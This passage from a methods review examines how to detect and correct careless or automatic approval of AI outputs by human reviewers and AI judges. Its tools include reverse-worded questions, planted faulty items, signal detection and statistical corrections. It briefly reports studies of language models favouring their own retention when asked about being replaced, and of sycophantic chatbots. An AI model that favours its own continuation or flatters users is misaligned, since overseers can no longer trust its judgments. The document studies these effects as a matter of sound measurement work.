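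The proposed mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test the probes. Reviewers could learn to type "looks fine" as automatically as they click "approve", or copy a reason from the AI's own summary. Recording an independent view first also takes time, and for a long report it could mean doing most of the work the user wanted the AI to do.

The closest direct test is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). In it, 214 people did writing tasks with help from an AI system, which produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft and accepting or rejecting it, one group answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

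The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Combining the two kinds of question gave no clear benefit and may have done harm. But participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that chose by asking users could pick the less effective kind.

These results support asking people to examine an assumption, which is a narrower request than asking them to justify every approval. The experiment used writing tasks and doesn't show whether the questions would still work after 50 permission prompts. Reducing overreliance is also not enough for a developer, who needs people to keep accepting good drafts.

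Ghosh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think about an AI's suggestion reduced overreliance more than showing them an explanation did. People found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Explanations written by the AI can increase overreliance, because users take them as a sign of competence. It therefore matters that the reviewer, not the AI, supplies the reasons.

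### One question in eight forms

The table rewrites "Do you approve of this answer?" for each remedy. The wordings are illustrations. Only the last resembles one that researchers appear to have tested as a remedy for careless approval of AI outputs.

| Remedy | Sample wording | What it can show | What it can't show | Tested as a remedy on AI outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance-minimising | "Choose one: I like the approach and would use this answer; I like the approach but would not use this answer; I dislike the approach." | Whether people who like the approach would use the answer | Whether the answer is correct | No known test |
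| Certainty follow-up | "Do you approve of this answer? If so, how sure are you, from 1 to 10?" | How many approvals are hesitant | Whether confident approvals are right | No known test |
| Cheap talk | "People often approve answers they would reject after checking. Answer as if you had to rely on this one. Do you approve of it?" | How approval changes, if other raters get no warning | Which of the two approval rates is right | No known test |
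| Consequence statement | "We will release this model only if most testers approve its answers. Do you approve of this one?" | What people answer when they believe it matters | Whether they are judging the answer or trying to influence the release | No known test |
| Item-specific question | "How accurate is this answer: not at all, partly, mostly or completely?" | How accurate people think it is | Whether that is accurate enough | No known test for acquiescence |
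| Choice between descriptions | "Which is closer to your view: 'I could use this as it is' or 'I would have to correct it first'?" | Whether people consider it usable | How serious its faults are | No known test for acquiescence |
| Choice between answers | "Which answer is better, A or B?" | Which one people prefer | Whether either is acceptable | No known test for acquiescence |
| Reasons before approval | "What important assumption does this answer make? Do you still approve of it?" | Whether people can identify something to check | Whether they checked it | Yes, with similar questions about AI plans |

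The word "still" in the last example could suggest to raters that they ought to have doubts. A developer can measure such effects by randomly assigning raters to the old or new wording and having both groups judge the same answers.

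## Which experiments separate approval from automatic yeses?

Researchers can tell approval from automatic yeses in two ways. They can change something that shouldn't affect a considered answer, such as which button is preselected, and see whether the answers change. Or they can change the quality of the output and see whether the answers change with it. AI researchers have used parts of most of the designs below, but no published study appears to have combined them to measure how often people approve a new model out of habit.

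| What researchers vary | What they compare | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the question | Yes to "Is this answer accurate?" and yes to "Is this answer inaccurate?" | The two shares add up to more than 100% (acquiescence) |
| Preselected answer | Approval with "approve", "reject" or nothing preselected | Approval follows the preselection (default acceptance) |
| The label "current" | Approval of the same version as "current" and as "new" | Approval is higher for "current" (status quo bias) |
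| Order of the items | Approval of the same item in first place and in later places | Approval of bad items rises with position (habituation) |
| Planted good and bad items | Approval of each | The two rates are close (poor discrimination) |
| Number of faults | Approval at each step | Approval levels off well above zero (automatic yeses) |

### The question and the preselected answer

Suppose researchers test for acquiescence with reverse-worded questions, asking one group whether an answer is accurate and another whether it is inaccurate. In the first group 70% say yes, and in the second 45% do. The total is 115%, so if nobody habitually says no, about 15% of people would say yes to either question. Among everyone else, about 65% consider the answer accurate ((0.70 − 0.15) / 0.85).

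The calculation works only if the two questions are true opposites, which "Is it good?" and "Is it bad?" are not. Negative questions are a problem too, because it isn't clear whether a yes means agreement. Braun therefore avoided phrases such as "don't you agree", which an earlier test of language models had used.

Questions in both directions also allow a stricter score when the researcher knows the right answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) calculates a model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is yes and those whose right answer is no, then takes the lower figure. A model that always says yes therefore scores zero, even if yes is the right answer to most of the questions.

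A test of default acceptance needs one group for each default and another with no preselected answer. The default also has to be unrelated to quality. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), AI agents chose between baskets of prizes in a game. The default was the basket with the most points before weighting, so accepting it was often sensible. To account for this, the researchers identified the same basket in games without a default and compared how often agents chose it with and without the default.

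*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) randomly gave 600 people opt-in or opt-out versions of questions about organ donation and green energy, then gave the same versions to AI simulations of those people. A developer could test an approval button the same way to learn whether simulated raters react to a default as real ones do.

*Think Before You Accept* (2026) compared students who could accept or reject all of an AI system's writing suggestions at once with students who had to decide on each of eight suggestions, with or without giving a written reason. Because the first group could reject everything as easily as accept it, the design tests the effect of convenience rather than of a preselected yes, though bulk approval is easy to confuse with a default.

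### The label

The swapped-label design has a close precedent in research on authorship. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had AI models choose between texts by people and texts by AI, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Without labels, the models chose the AI text 49.7% of the time. With neutrally worded labels, they chose it 39.6% of the time when the labels were correct and 62.7% when the AI text was labelled as human. The effect of the label is half the gap between the two labelled results, or about 12 percentage points. The average of those results is about 51%, close to the unlabelled result, so the effects of the two labellings nearly cancel out.

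Researchers also have to swap the order of the options, because the current model might be chosen more often if it is always listed first. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) asked a model to choose between its own earlier, wrong answer and a physician's correct one. The model kept its own answer 70.7% of the time when that answer was listed as A and 68.5% when it was listed as B, so position explains very little of this preference.

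That control doesn't show whether the model kept its answer because the answer was its own or because the reasoning still seemed convincing. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) tested this by telling a model that its earlier answer had come from a different model. The model then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which was not a significant difference. The tendency to stick with an earlier answer therefore seems to depend on the model being told that the answer is its own.

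A label can also contain useful information. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) gave the model Gemma 4 two conflicting recommendations, labelled "Recent" and "Stale", and varied the labels and the order so that any preference for the recommended words would cancel out. Even with this control, an effect of the label isn't necessarily a bias, because following the more recent guideline is usually correct. Someone who reads "new version" may likewise reasonably assume that the developer has improved the model.

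Labels can change people's experience too. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports that a system's description affected how people rated performance after using it. Warning people to expect little may not remove this effect. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people did better with a fake AI system even after researchers told them it would perform poorly. A group that sees no label is therefore a better baseline than one that sees an unflattering label.

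Researchers should also assign labeled models to participants instead of letting them choose. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 people chose between AI models, and those who picked the "eco-friendly" one were less satisfied and rated its quality lower. This may be a placebo effect, as Klesel and Messer call it, but people who chose the eco-friendly model may also have differed from the others in what they expected or how they rate things.

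### First answers and later ones

Researchers can show each person the items in a random order and compare how often people approve an item when it comes first with how often they approve it when it comes later. Boredom with earlier items or comparison with them can't affect the first answer, although habits from people's own work may.

However, each person gives only one first answer. If 2,000 people each rate 20 items, only about 100 of them see any given item first, so the approval rate for that item has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points either way. Pooling all 2,000 first answers reduces the margin to about two points for the overall approval rate.

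A change in approval rate as people rate more items is easier to interpret if some items are known to be good and others bad. People who start approving more of both have probably become less attentive, while those who approve more of the good ones and fewer of the bad ones have learned the task. Everyone should also rate the same number of items, because otherwise the late answers come only from people who got that far. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers had this weakness.

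Raters' standards can also drift over months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses votes from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two AI models and can vote that both are bad. It tracks votes on fixed pairs of models over time and argues that raters' standards have risen, which would lower approval, whereas habituation would raise it.

Even with the models held fixed, the votes could have changed because people asked harder questions, the companies served the models differently, or the site's design changed. The researchers therefore adjusted for features of the prompts and repeated the analysis on easy, single-question conversations in English. They also compared jumps in the votes at each redesign with jumps at arbitrary dates. Developers who track thumbs-up rates could similarly keep one old model in the test as a reference.

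### Planted good and bad items

Researchers can plant bad items to measure the false approval rate, but they also need to plant good items to measure false alarms. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system could have found more errors by objecting to almost everything.

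All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had removed information from a paper. A test of AI answers should therefore include some that leave out a warning or condition, as well as some that contain false statements. Otherwise a reviewer who spots false statements but misses omissions will look better than they are.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used both altered and correct items. An AI judge scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and pacing, and the researchers changed some of its scores by at least two points. Twelve experts scored the videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed. They knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

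The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of 80 scores that were roughly correct. If every other response counts as acceptance, they accepted 56% of the bad scores and 90% of the good ones, a gap of 34 percentage points. This overstates acceptance because it includes experts who chose the middle of the scale. One researcher also set the reference scores after seeing the AI's comments, so the "correct" scores may be slightly biased in the AI's favour.

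Experts seldom acted on their disagreement with the AI. They revised their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. They may still have noticed the errors, since an expert who rejects a bad AI score has no reason to revise a good one of their own. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand whether they are measuring what people say about an output or what they do with it.

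Researchers can also use planted items to compare ways of asking for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took participants through a simulated day of 18 actions by an AI assistant. Everyone got the same descriptions, but the groups differed in which actions needed permission, ran automatically or were blocked. The instructions said there were no right or wrong answers, which helps to hide the test but may also encourage people to treat an overstep as a matter of taste.

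Planted faults should be rare. If a fifth of an agent's commands are dangerous, participants will soon notice and read more carefully than they would at work.

### Outputs made worse in known steps

Economists test for yea-saying by raising the price until almost nobody could want the good. Researchers can test approval of AI outputs the same way by adding errors. Suppose 93% of people approve an answer with no errors, 58% approve it with two, and 30% approve it with eight. If 30% still approve it with 16 errors, then about 30% of people are probably approving without reading. As with very high prices, that figure may understate the bias for ordinary mistakes.

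Each step has to make the output clearly worse. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, ensured this by writing answers that met from zero to all five of a task's requirements. The better answer in each pair met every requirement that the worse one met, plus at least one more. Three AI judges picked the better answer 61%, 94% and 100% of the time when the answers differed by one requirement, and all three picked it every time when they differed by five.

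Usami and colleagues also gave the 94% judge a stricter instruction. With the original instruction, the judge picked a winner in about 26% of comparisons between answers that met the same requirements. The stricter instruction reduced that to zero, but the judge then recognised a one-requirement difference only 50% of the time and called most of the remaining pairs ties. Testing only equally good answers would have made the stricter instruction look like a clear improvement.

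Agents need a different method because they produce a series of actions. *GAUGE* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations with the same instructions. It damaged some of them by limiting how much the model could write or how many steps it could take, or by ending the task at the first badly formed command. Automatic checks gave the damaged configurations an average score of 0.05 and the others 0.65. A judge that doesn't rank the damaged ones last is unreliable, but because the gap is so wide, a judge that does could still miss a small decline.

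People can also miss large faults. In Dong and colleagues' study, experts caught 29% of planted errors when the score was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three, and 55% when it was off by four.

Changing quality in known steps also lets researchers measure how much extra quality it takes to offset a bias. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) asked language models to recommend products. A fictional brand with the same specifications as its established competitors won only 3.6% to 6.0% of the time, but the smallest improvement tested raised that to between 64% and 80%. The paper estimates that a 7.3% discount would be enough for the fictional brand to win half the time, so a small advantage can offset a bias that looks overwhelming when the products are equal.

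The 7.3% is an estimate between two tested levels, and it combines models that behaved very differently. With the smallest improvement in customer ratings, Claude chose the fictional brand 22% of the time and GPT 92%. A developer could still use this method to find out how much better a new model has to be before half of its users accept the change.

### A crossed experiment with two models

To separate status quo bias from acquiescence, researchers have to vary the question as well as the label. For example, they could show participants outputs from models A and B, randomly label one model as current, and randomly ask either "Should we replace it?" or "Should we keep it?"

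Suppose also that 30% of participants always say yes, 10% always stay with the current model, and 60% judge the outputs. Of those who judge, 40% prefer B.

| Question | Always say yes | Always stay | Judge, and say yes | Total yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is current. Replace it with B? | 30% | 0% | 24% | 54% |
| B is current. Replace it with A? | 30% | 0% | 36% | 66% |
| A is current. Keep it? | 30% | 10% | 36% | 76% |
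| B is current. Keep it? | 30% | 10% | 24% | 64% |

A majority answers yes to each of the four questions. A company that uses A and asks only whether to replace it with B will conclude that people want B, even though most people who judged the models prefer A.

The four totals are enough to recover the groups. Let y be the share who always say yes, s the share who always stay, j the share who judge, and p the share of judges who prefer B. Each judge would say yes to exactly one of the two replacement questions, while someone who always says yes would accept both. The two replacement shares therefore add up to

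R = 2y + j = 1 + y − s = 0.54 + 0.66 = 1.20

because j = 1 − y − s. People who always stay would say yes to both questions about keeping the current model, so those shares add up to

K = 2y + 2s + j = 1 + y + s = 0.76 + 0.64 = 1.40

Half the difference between K and R gives the share who always stay:

s = (1.40 − 1.20) / 2 = 0.10

Putting s back into the equation for R gives the share who always say yes:

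y = R − 1 + s = 1.20 − 1 + 0.10 = 0.30

That leaves 60% who judge. The always-yes group adds the same amount to both replacement shares, so the difference between them comes from the judges:

0.54 − 0.66 = j·p − j·(1 − p) = 0.60·(2p − 1)

Solving this gives p = 0.40. The questions about keeping a model should show the same 12-point gap in favour of A. If the two gaps differ by more than chance would explain, one of the assumptions is wrong.

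The calculation assumes that each group is the same size for all four questions, which random assignment makes likely in a large sample. It also assumes that the labels and wordings have no other effects, and that nobody always says no. With 500 people per question, the 10% and the 30% would each have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Habitual no-sayers also make the result less precise. If a share n always say no, then R = 1 + y − s − n and K = 1 + y + s − n. Half the difference is still s, but the next step gives y − n instead of y. The same four results would appear if 35% always said yes, 5% always said no, 10% always stayed, and 38% of the remaining judges preferred B. In the most extreme combination that fits, 54% always say yes and none of the remaining judges prefer B. Most of the remaining judges prefer A in every combination that fits.

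People who always want the newest model would similarly cancel out some of those who always keep the current one. Someone who sees no difference between the models also has good reason to keep the current one, so the 10% may include indifferent people as well as biased ones.

In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues ran half of this design on questions about minority rights. Some people read that the law denied a right and voted on whether to grant it, while others read that the law granted the right and voted on whether to remove it. According to the online appendix, 70% of the first group would grant the right and 76% of the second would refuse to remove it, so 24% said yes to removing it.

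The two yes shares add up to 0.94. If nobody always said no, the people who always chose the existing law outnumbered those who always said yes by six percentage points. But the two groups could have been 6% and 0% of respondents, or 16% and 10%, and only questions that proposed keeping the law would distinguish these cases. The wordings also weren't always exact opposites. On tribal gambling, one proposed allowing high-stakes gambling and the other proposed banning all gambling.

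The closest match in AI research is *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). It told language models that they were the system in use, a candidate to replace it, or neither, then asked either whether to switch or whether to keep the current system. Some of the wordings differ in more than direction, such as "Should we make this switch?" and "Should we fight to retain it?" In two of the three roles, the model was also told it was one of the systems being compared, so the results concern self-preference more than the habits of a neutral reviewer.

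In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot, then said whether they wanted the same one or a different one next time. They did not know which model they had used, and the researchers carried out the choice for some of them. People who had used GPT-5.2 wanted to keep their chatbot 5.6 percentage points more often than people who had used the older GPT-4o. A habit of staying with the same chatbot should raise both shares, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

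### Two identical versions

Researchers can also run the experiment with two identical versions. If someone agrees to replace a model with an exact copy, that yes shouldn't count towards the false approval rate, because the change does neither good nor harm.

Changing only the label on a set of outputs can show whether the label affects approval. Suppose one group approves 80% of the outputs when they are labelled "current", and another group approves 70% of the same outputs when they are labelled "new". Because the outputs are the same, the label must have caused any difference beyond chance. A gap between answers to "Keep it?" and "Replace it?" is harder to interpret, because it may only reflect indifference.

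Participants may suspect a trick if they see the same text twice. Researchers can instead have one model answer each prompt twice and randomly choose which set of answers to call new. One set may be slightly better by chance, but swapping the labels cancels that out.

An AI judge can pass an identical-answer test and still be unreliable, because a judge that called every pair a tie would also pass. In Usami and colleagues' main study, two Qwen models compared 102 pairs of identical answers under a neutral and a stricter instruction, and never picked a winner. When the answers differed, the models chose the better one 82% and 87% of the time under the neutral instruction, but only 59% and 79% under the stricter one.

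An older model in the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly judged 40 pairs of identical texts to be ties. When the answers differed in wording but met the same requirements, it always picked a winner, and in 58 of 60 pairs it chose the same position after the researchers swapped the answers. A test that uses only identical texts can therefore miss position bias.

Researchers should check that near-copies are equally good. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), people compared such pairs without knowing which result the researchers expected. They judged separately whether the final answers were equivalent and whether one had more complete support, because two answers can reach the same conclusion with reasoning of different quality.

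### How many people to ask

Many of these effects may be only a few percentage points, so the experiments have to be large. For two groups that each answer one question, the number needed per group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected yes shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a rise in approval from 50% to 55% after a change of wording takes about 1,560 people per wording, or 3,120 in total. A rise from 90% to 95% takes about 430 per wording, because answers vary less when nearly everyone says yes. An effect half as large needs about four times as many people.

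The crossed experiment doesn't need more people in total. The share of people who always stay equals the average share of yes answers to the "keep" questions minus the average for the "replace" questions, so all four groups contribute to the estimate. About 780 people per question, again 3,120 in total, would be enough to detect a share of 5%.

A smaller study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), recruited 700 people for each of four conditions, which used the same sycophantic chatbot and differed only in the label above the chat. The researchers wanted to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, which is about 7.5 percentage points for a yes-or-no question near 50%. With 700 people per group, a study would miss a five-point effect on such a question slightly more than half the time.

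Asking each person to rate several items reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be alike. If each person rates 10 items and the correlation between any two of their answers is 0.2, the study needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many ratings as it would with one rating per person, or about 4,370 ratings per wording from about 440 people.

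Comparisons between similar models also produce many ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a typical tie rate of 21.1% for closely matched pairs of models on Arena, compared with 11.4% for all pairs with enough votes. Researchers who discard these ties therefore need about a quarter more votes. The paper estimates that such comparisons need thousands of judgements no matter how researchers count ties.

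Only ratings of bad items help measure a five-point change in the false approval rate. If one item in 20 has a planted fault and each person rates 20 items, 1,560 people per wording would produce 31,200 ratings, of which only 1,560 would be of bad items.

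## How can a biased approval rate be corrected?

Researchers can use planted items to measure how often reviewers approve good items (h) and bad ones (f), then combine those rates with the overall approval rate to estimate the share of items that deserve approval. This works well if reviewers clearly distinguish good items from bad. If h and f are close, small errors in either can change the estimate drastically, and it is often better to have experts judge a few hundred items directly.

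### Working back from the approval rate

The approval equation can be written as A = f + q·(h − f), where A is the approval rate and q is the share of good items. Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by h − f gives

q = (A − f) / (h − f)

Suppose an AI judge approves 96% of good outputs and 75% of bad ones, roughly like the judges that Jain and colleagues tested. If it approves 93% of a model's outputs, then about 86% of all the model's outputs are good, since (0.93 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) ≈ 0.86.

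Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, because tests miss some ill people and wrongly flag some healthy ones.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to 225 pregnant people in East Africa, of whom 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 3.1% of uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty came from the validation study, which included only 32 uninfected people.

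### Smaller differences between models

Bias also makes differences between models look smaller. If the same h and f apply to two models, subtracting one approval equation from the other gives

A₂ − A₁ = (h − f)·(q₂ − q₁)

With h = 0.96 and f = 0.75, a true difference of 10 points appears as 2.1 points. If 85% of one model's outputs are good and 95% of another's are, the judge approves 92.9% and 95.0%. It overstates the weaker model by about eight points and is nearly right about the stronger one. A flawless model would score 96%, because the judge rejects 4% of good outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the approval rate is too high when q is below f / (1 − h + f), which is about 95% for this judge, and too low when q is above it.

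Dividing the 2.1 points by 0.21 restores the original 10-point difference but makes the chance error nearly five times as large. With this judge, a developer would need about 2,030 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 140 with a perfect judge.

The same shrinkage affects studies of factors that make approval more likely, such as answer length. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, showed that standard regression methods give wrong results when some yes-or-no outcomes are misclassified, and proposed a modified method. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* explains that the measured effects shrink in proportion to the sum of the two error rates, provided the errors are unrelated to the factors under study. The judge above wrongly rejects 4% of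 good outputs and wrongly approves 75% of bad ones, a sum of 79%, so the measured effects would be 21% of the true ones.

The modified method estimates the error rates together with the effects. This is possible because approval levels off at f for very bad outputs and at h for excellent ones. Similarly, yea-saying keeps the share of yes answers in a valuation survey above zero even at very high bids. If the data contain few outputs at either extreme, the estimates depend heavily on the curve the researcher assumes.

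### When the correction breaks down

The figures for Claude Code show how fragile the correction can be. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 86.4% of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a planted dangerous command. These rates come from different groups, so combining them is only illustrative, and h is unknown.

| Assumed approval of good commands (h) | Corrected share of good commands (q) |
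|---|---|
| 100% | 78% |
| 99% | 84% |
| 98% | 91% |
| 97% | 100% |
| 96% | 110% |

Lowering h from 100% to 98% raises the result from 78% to 91%. The result in the last row is impossible. Edwards and colleagues explain that a result below 0% or above 100% means the chosen h and f could not have produced the observed rate. One of them may be wrong, or may come from a study too different from the current one.

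Even a possible result can be wrong for the same reasons. If q were 78%, users should refuse more than a fifth of the commands Claude Code prompts them about, which is hard to believe when most are probably routine. More likely, nearly all the commands are good and users refuse about 3% of those. In that case, the 97% almost entirely measures h and is very weak evidence of how users respond to dangerous commands.

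The false approval rate also varies with the setting. In one condition of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions that appeared in permission prompts. In another, where participants' own rules determined which actions reached a prompt, they approved 66.8%. The rules may have removed the actions people objected to most from the prompts. If f were 40.3% for Claude Code's users and h were 100%, q would be 95% rather than 78%.

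The estimate of q becomes more uncertain as h and f approach each other. Even if h and f are known exactly, an error of one point in the approval rate becomes an error of 1 / (h − f) points in q. The error in q is two points when h − f is 0.50, almost nine when it is 0.116, and 20 when it is 0.05. When h equals f, reviewers approve the same share of items whatever the quality, so the formula divides by zero.

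Usually h and f are estimates too. With n ordinary ratings, m planted good items and r planted bad ones, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[A(1 − A)/n + q²·h(1 − h)/m + (1 − q)²·f(1 − f)/r] / (h − f)

Suppose the observed approval rate, A, is 0.97. Using 100 planted good items and 100 planted bad ones, researchers estimate that raters approve 0.98 of good items (h) and 0.864 of bad items (f). Even with unlimited ordinary ratings, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 22 points. Planting 1,000 good items reduces the margin to about eight points, while planting 1,000 bad ones instead barely changes it, because most items are good and an error in h therefore affects far more of them than an error in f. The best mix depends on the rates, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends running a small pilot to choose it.

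Researchers can also find the range for the corrected share by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. The researchers drew new values of h and f 10,000 times to reflect the size of the validation sample, and also drew new samples of papers. But the validation sample contained no pairs in which both comments came from people. The simulation can't check whether the error rates also apply to those pairs, an assumption the paper calls "plausible but untested".

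Comparing two models is riskier, because a judge may be better at assessing one model's outputs than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same h and f put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% range of 19 to 49. The difference between h and f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

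Estimating h and f separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the range for Gemma then extended from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting h − f for each model and the difference between them. But a shared correction can mislead even when that difference is small. On mathematics questions, h − f did not differ significantly between the two models, and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

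### Poor judgement or a low bar for yes

A high false approval rate can mean that reviewers can't tell good items from bad, or that they can but say yes anyway. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone, distinguishes these two causes. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression of quality and that the reviewer says yes if the impression is above some threshold. It also assumes that the impressions of good and bad items form two overlapping bell curves with the same spread.

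Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means a readiness to say yes. If z(x) is the number of standard deviations below which a share x of a bell curve lies, then

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2

For h = 0.98 and f = 0.864, z(h) is 2.05 and z(f) is 1.10, so d′ is about 0.96 and c is about −1.58. The threshold is 1.1 standard deviations below the average bad item, so the reviewer rejects only items that seem much worse than a typical bad one. The AI judge with h = 0.96 and f = 0.75 has a similar d′ of 1.08 but a c of −1.21. Its gap between h and f is almost twice as large, mostly because its bias toward yes is weaker.

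Reviewers with a low d′ need better information or more expertise, while those with a strongly negative c need a different default or a reason to be stricter. These figures also depend on h. If h were 0.97 instead of 0.98, d′ would be 0.78, and if h were 0.999, d′ would be about 2.

*Judging the Judges* (2024) uses a different model, in which an AI judge properly assesses a share P of the answers and guesses on the rest, saying yes with probability g. This gives

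h = P + (1 − P)·g

f = (1 − P)·g

so P is simply h − f. For h = 0.98 and f = 0.864, the reviewer would assess 11.6% of the items and say yes to about 98% of the others.

The two models make different predictions about a stricter reviewer. Under signal detection theory, a reviewer who moved the threshold to the midpoint would approve 68% of good items and 32% of bad ones, a gap of 37 points. If the reviewer is guessing, reducing g to 50% would give 56% and 44%, and the gap would stay at 12 points, so strictness alone won't help if the reviewer isn't reading most of the items. Researchers could test which model is closer by giving reviewers a stricter instruction and measuring approval of planted items again.

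### A yes-saying term for each rater

Neither model shows why a reviewer says yes so easily, because a reviewer with low standards and one who agrees with everything can have the same h and f. Reverse-worded questions can distinguish the two.

Researchers ask each rater whether a random half of the items are accurate and whether the other half are inaccurate. In a simple model, b is the rater's tendency to say yes and v is how favourably the rater views the items:

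z(share of yes to "accurate") = b + v

z(share of yes to "inaccurate") = b − v

Adding the equations gives b, and subtracting them gives v. If a rater says yes to 84% of the "accurate" questions and 50% of the "inaccurate" ones, b and v are both about 0.5. Without the yes-saying term b, that rater would call about 69% of the answers accurate. If another rater says yes to 84% and 16%, b is zero and the 84% needs no correction.

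The 69% figure assumes that yes-saying shifts the rater's threshold. If the rater instead automatically says yes to a fixed share of questions, that share is 34% and the corrected figure is 76%. Both versions assume that the habit is equally strong in both directions. A full model estimates a separate value for every item and pulls the estimates for raters with few answers towards the group average. No published study appears to have fitted such a model to people's approvals of AI outputs.

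Other rater models estimate each rater's h and f from how often raters agree, without the right answers. They usually assume that raters make mistakes independently. If all the raters overlook the same fault, their agreement counts as evidence that the item is good. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that AI judges' errors are not independent, and that even panels of different models did worse than independence would predict.

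### Many cheap ratings and a few trusted ones

Developers can also correct an approval rate without estimating h and f. They have experts judge a random sample of the items, then subtract the cheap rater's average error on that sample from the cheap rater's overall approval rate. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

For example, suppose an AI judge approves 93% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 200 of those outputs, the judge approves 94% and experts approve 86%, so its approval rate is eight points too high. The corrected estimate is 93 − 8 = 85%.

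A refined version decides how much weight to give the cheap ratings:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's overall rate − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's ratings. The best value depends on how closely those ratings follow the experts'.

The table uses the variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. It assumes that 85% of the outputs are good, the judge has h = 0.96 and f = 0.75, experts label 200 random outputs, and the judge can rate an unlimited number.

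| Method | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction with h and f, estimated from the 200 labels | ±16 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±5.2 points |
| Experts' labels alone | ±4.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (about 0.4) | ±4.7 points |

Even unlimited ratings from this judge help only as much as about 18 more expert labels. If it approved 10% of bad outputs instead of 75%, the best margin would be about 2.8 points, and matching that with experts alone would take roughly 600 labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven AI judges on votes from Arena and found that none was accurate enough for correction with h and f to beat the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

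The correction with h and f can still be the better choice if the labelled items aren't a random sample. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the sample as in the full set. If the sample has a larger share of bad outputs than the full set, a judge that approves most of them will have a larger average error in the sample, and the method will subtract too much. A different mix of good and bad outputs doesn't bias the correction with h and f, as long as h and f stay the same, so it can use planted items that researchers chose deliberately or labels from an earlier test.

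### When there is only a preference

If an AI judge predicts which of two answers people will prefer, researchers can treat people's choices as the truth and correct the judge in the usual way. Fiedler points out that the same equation applies, with q as the share of people who prefer one of the answers.

The correction can't be applied when people rate whether they like a chatbot's tone, because no expert can say that someone was wrong to like it. Treating the majority view as correct doesn't solve the problem, because if 60% like the tone, it counts the honest opinions of the other 40% as errors. Planted mistakes don't help much either, since a user who misses a wrong date may still know whether an answer is too chatty.

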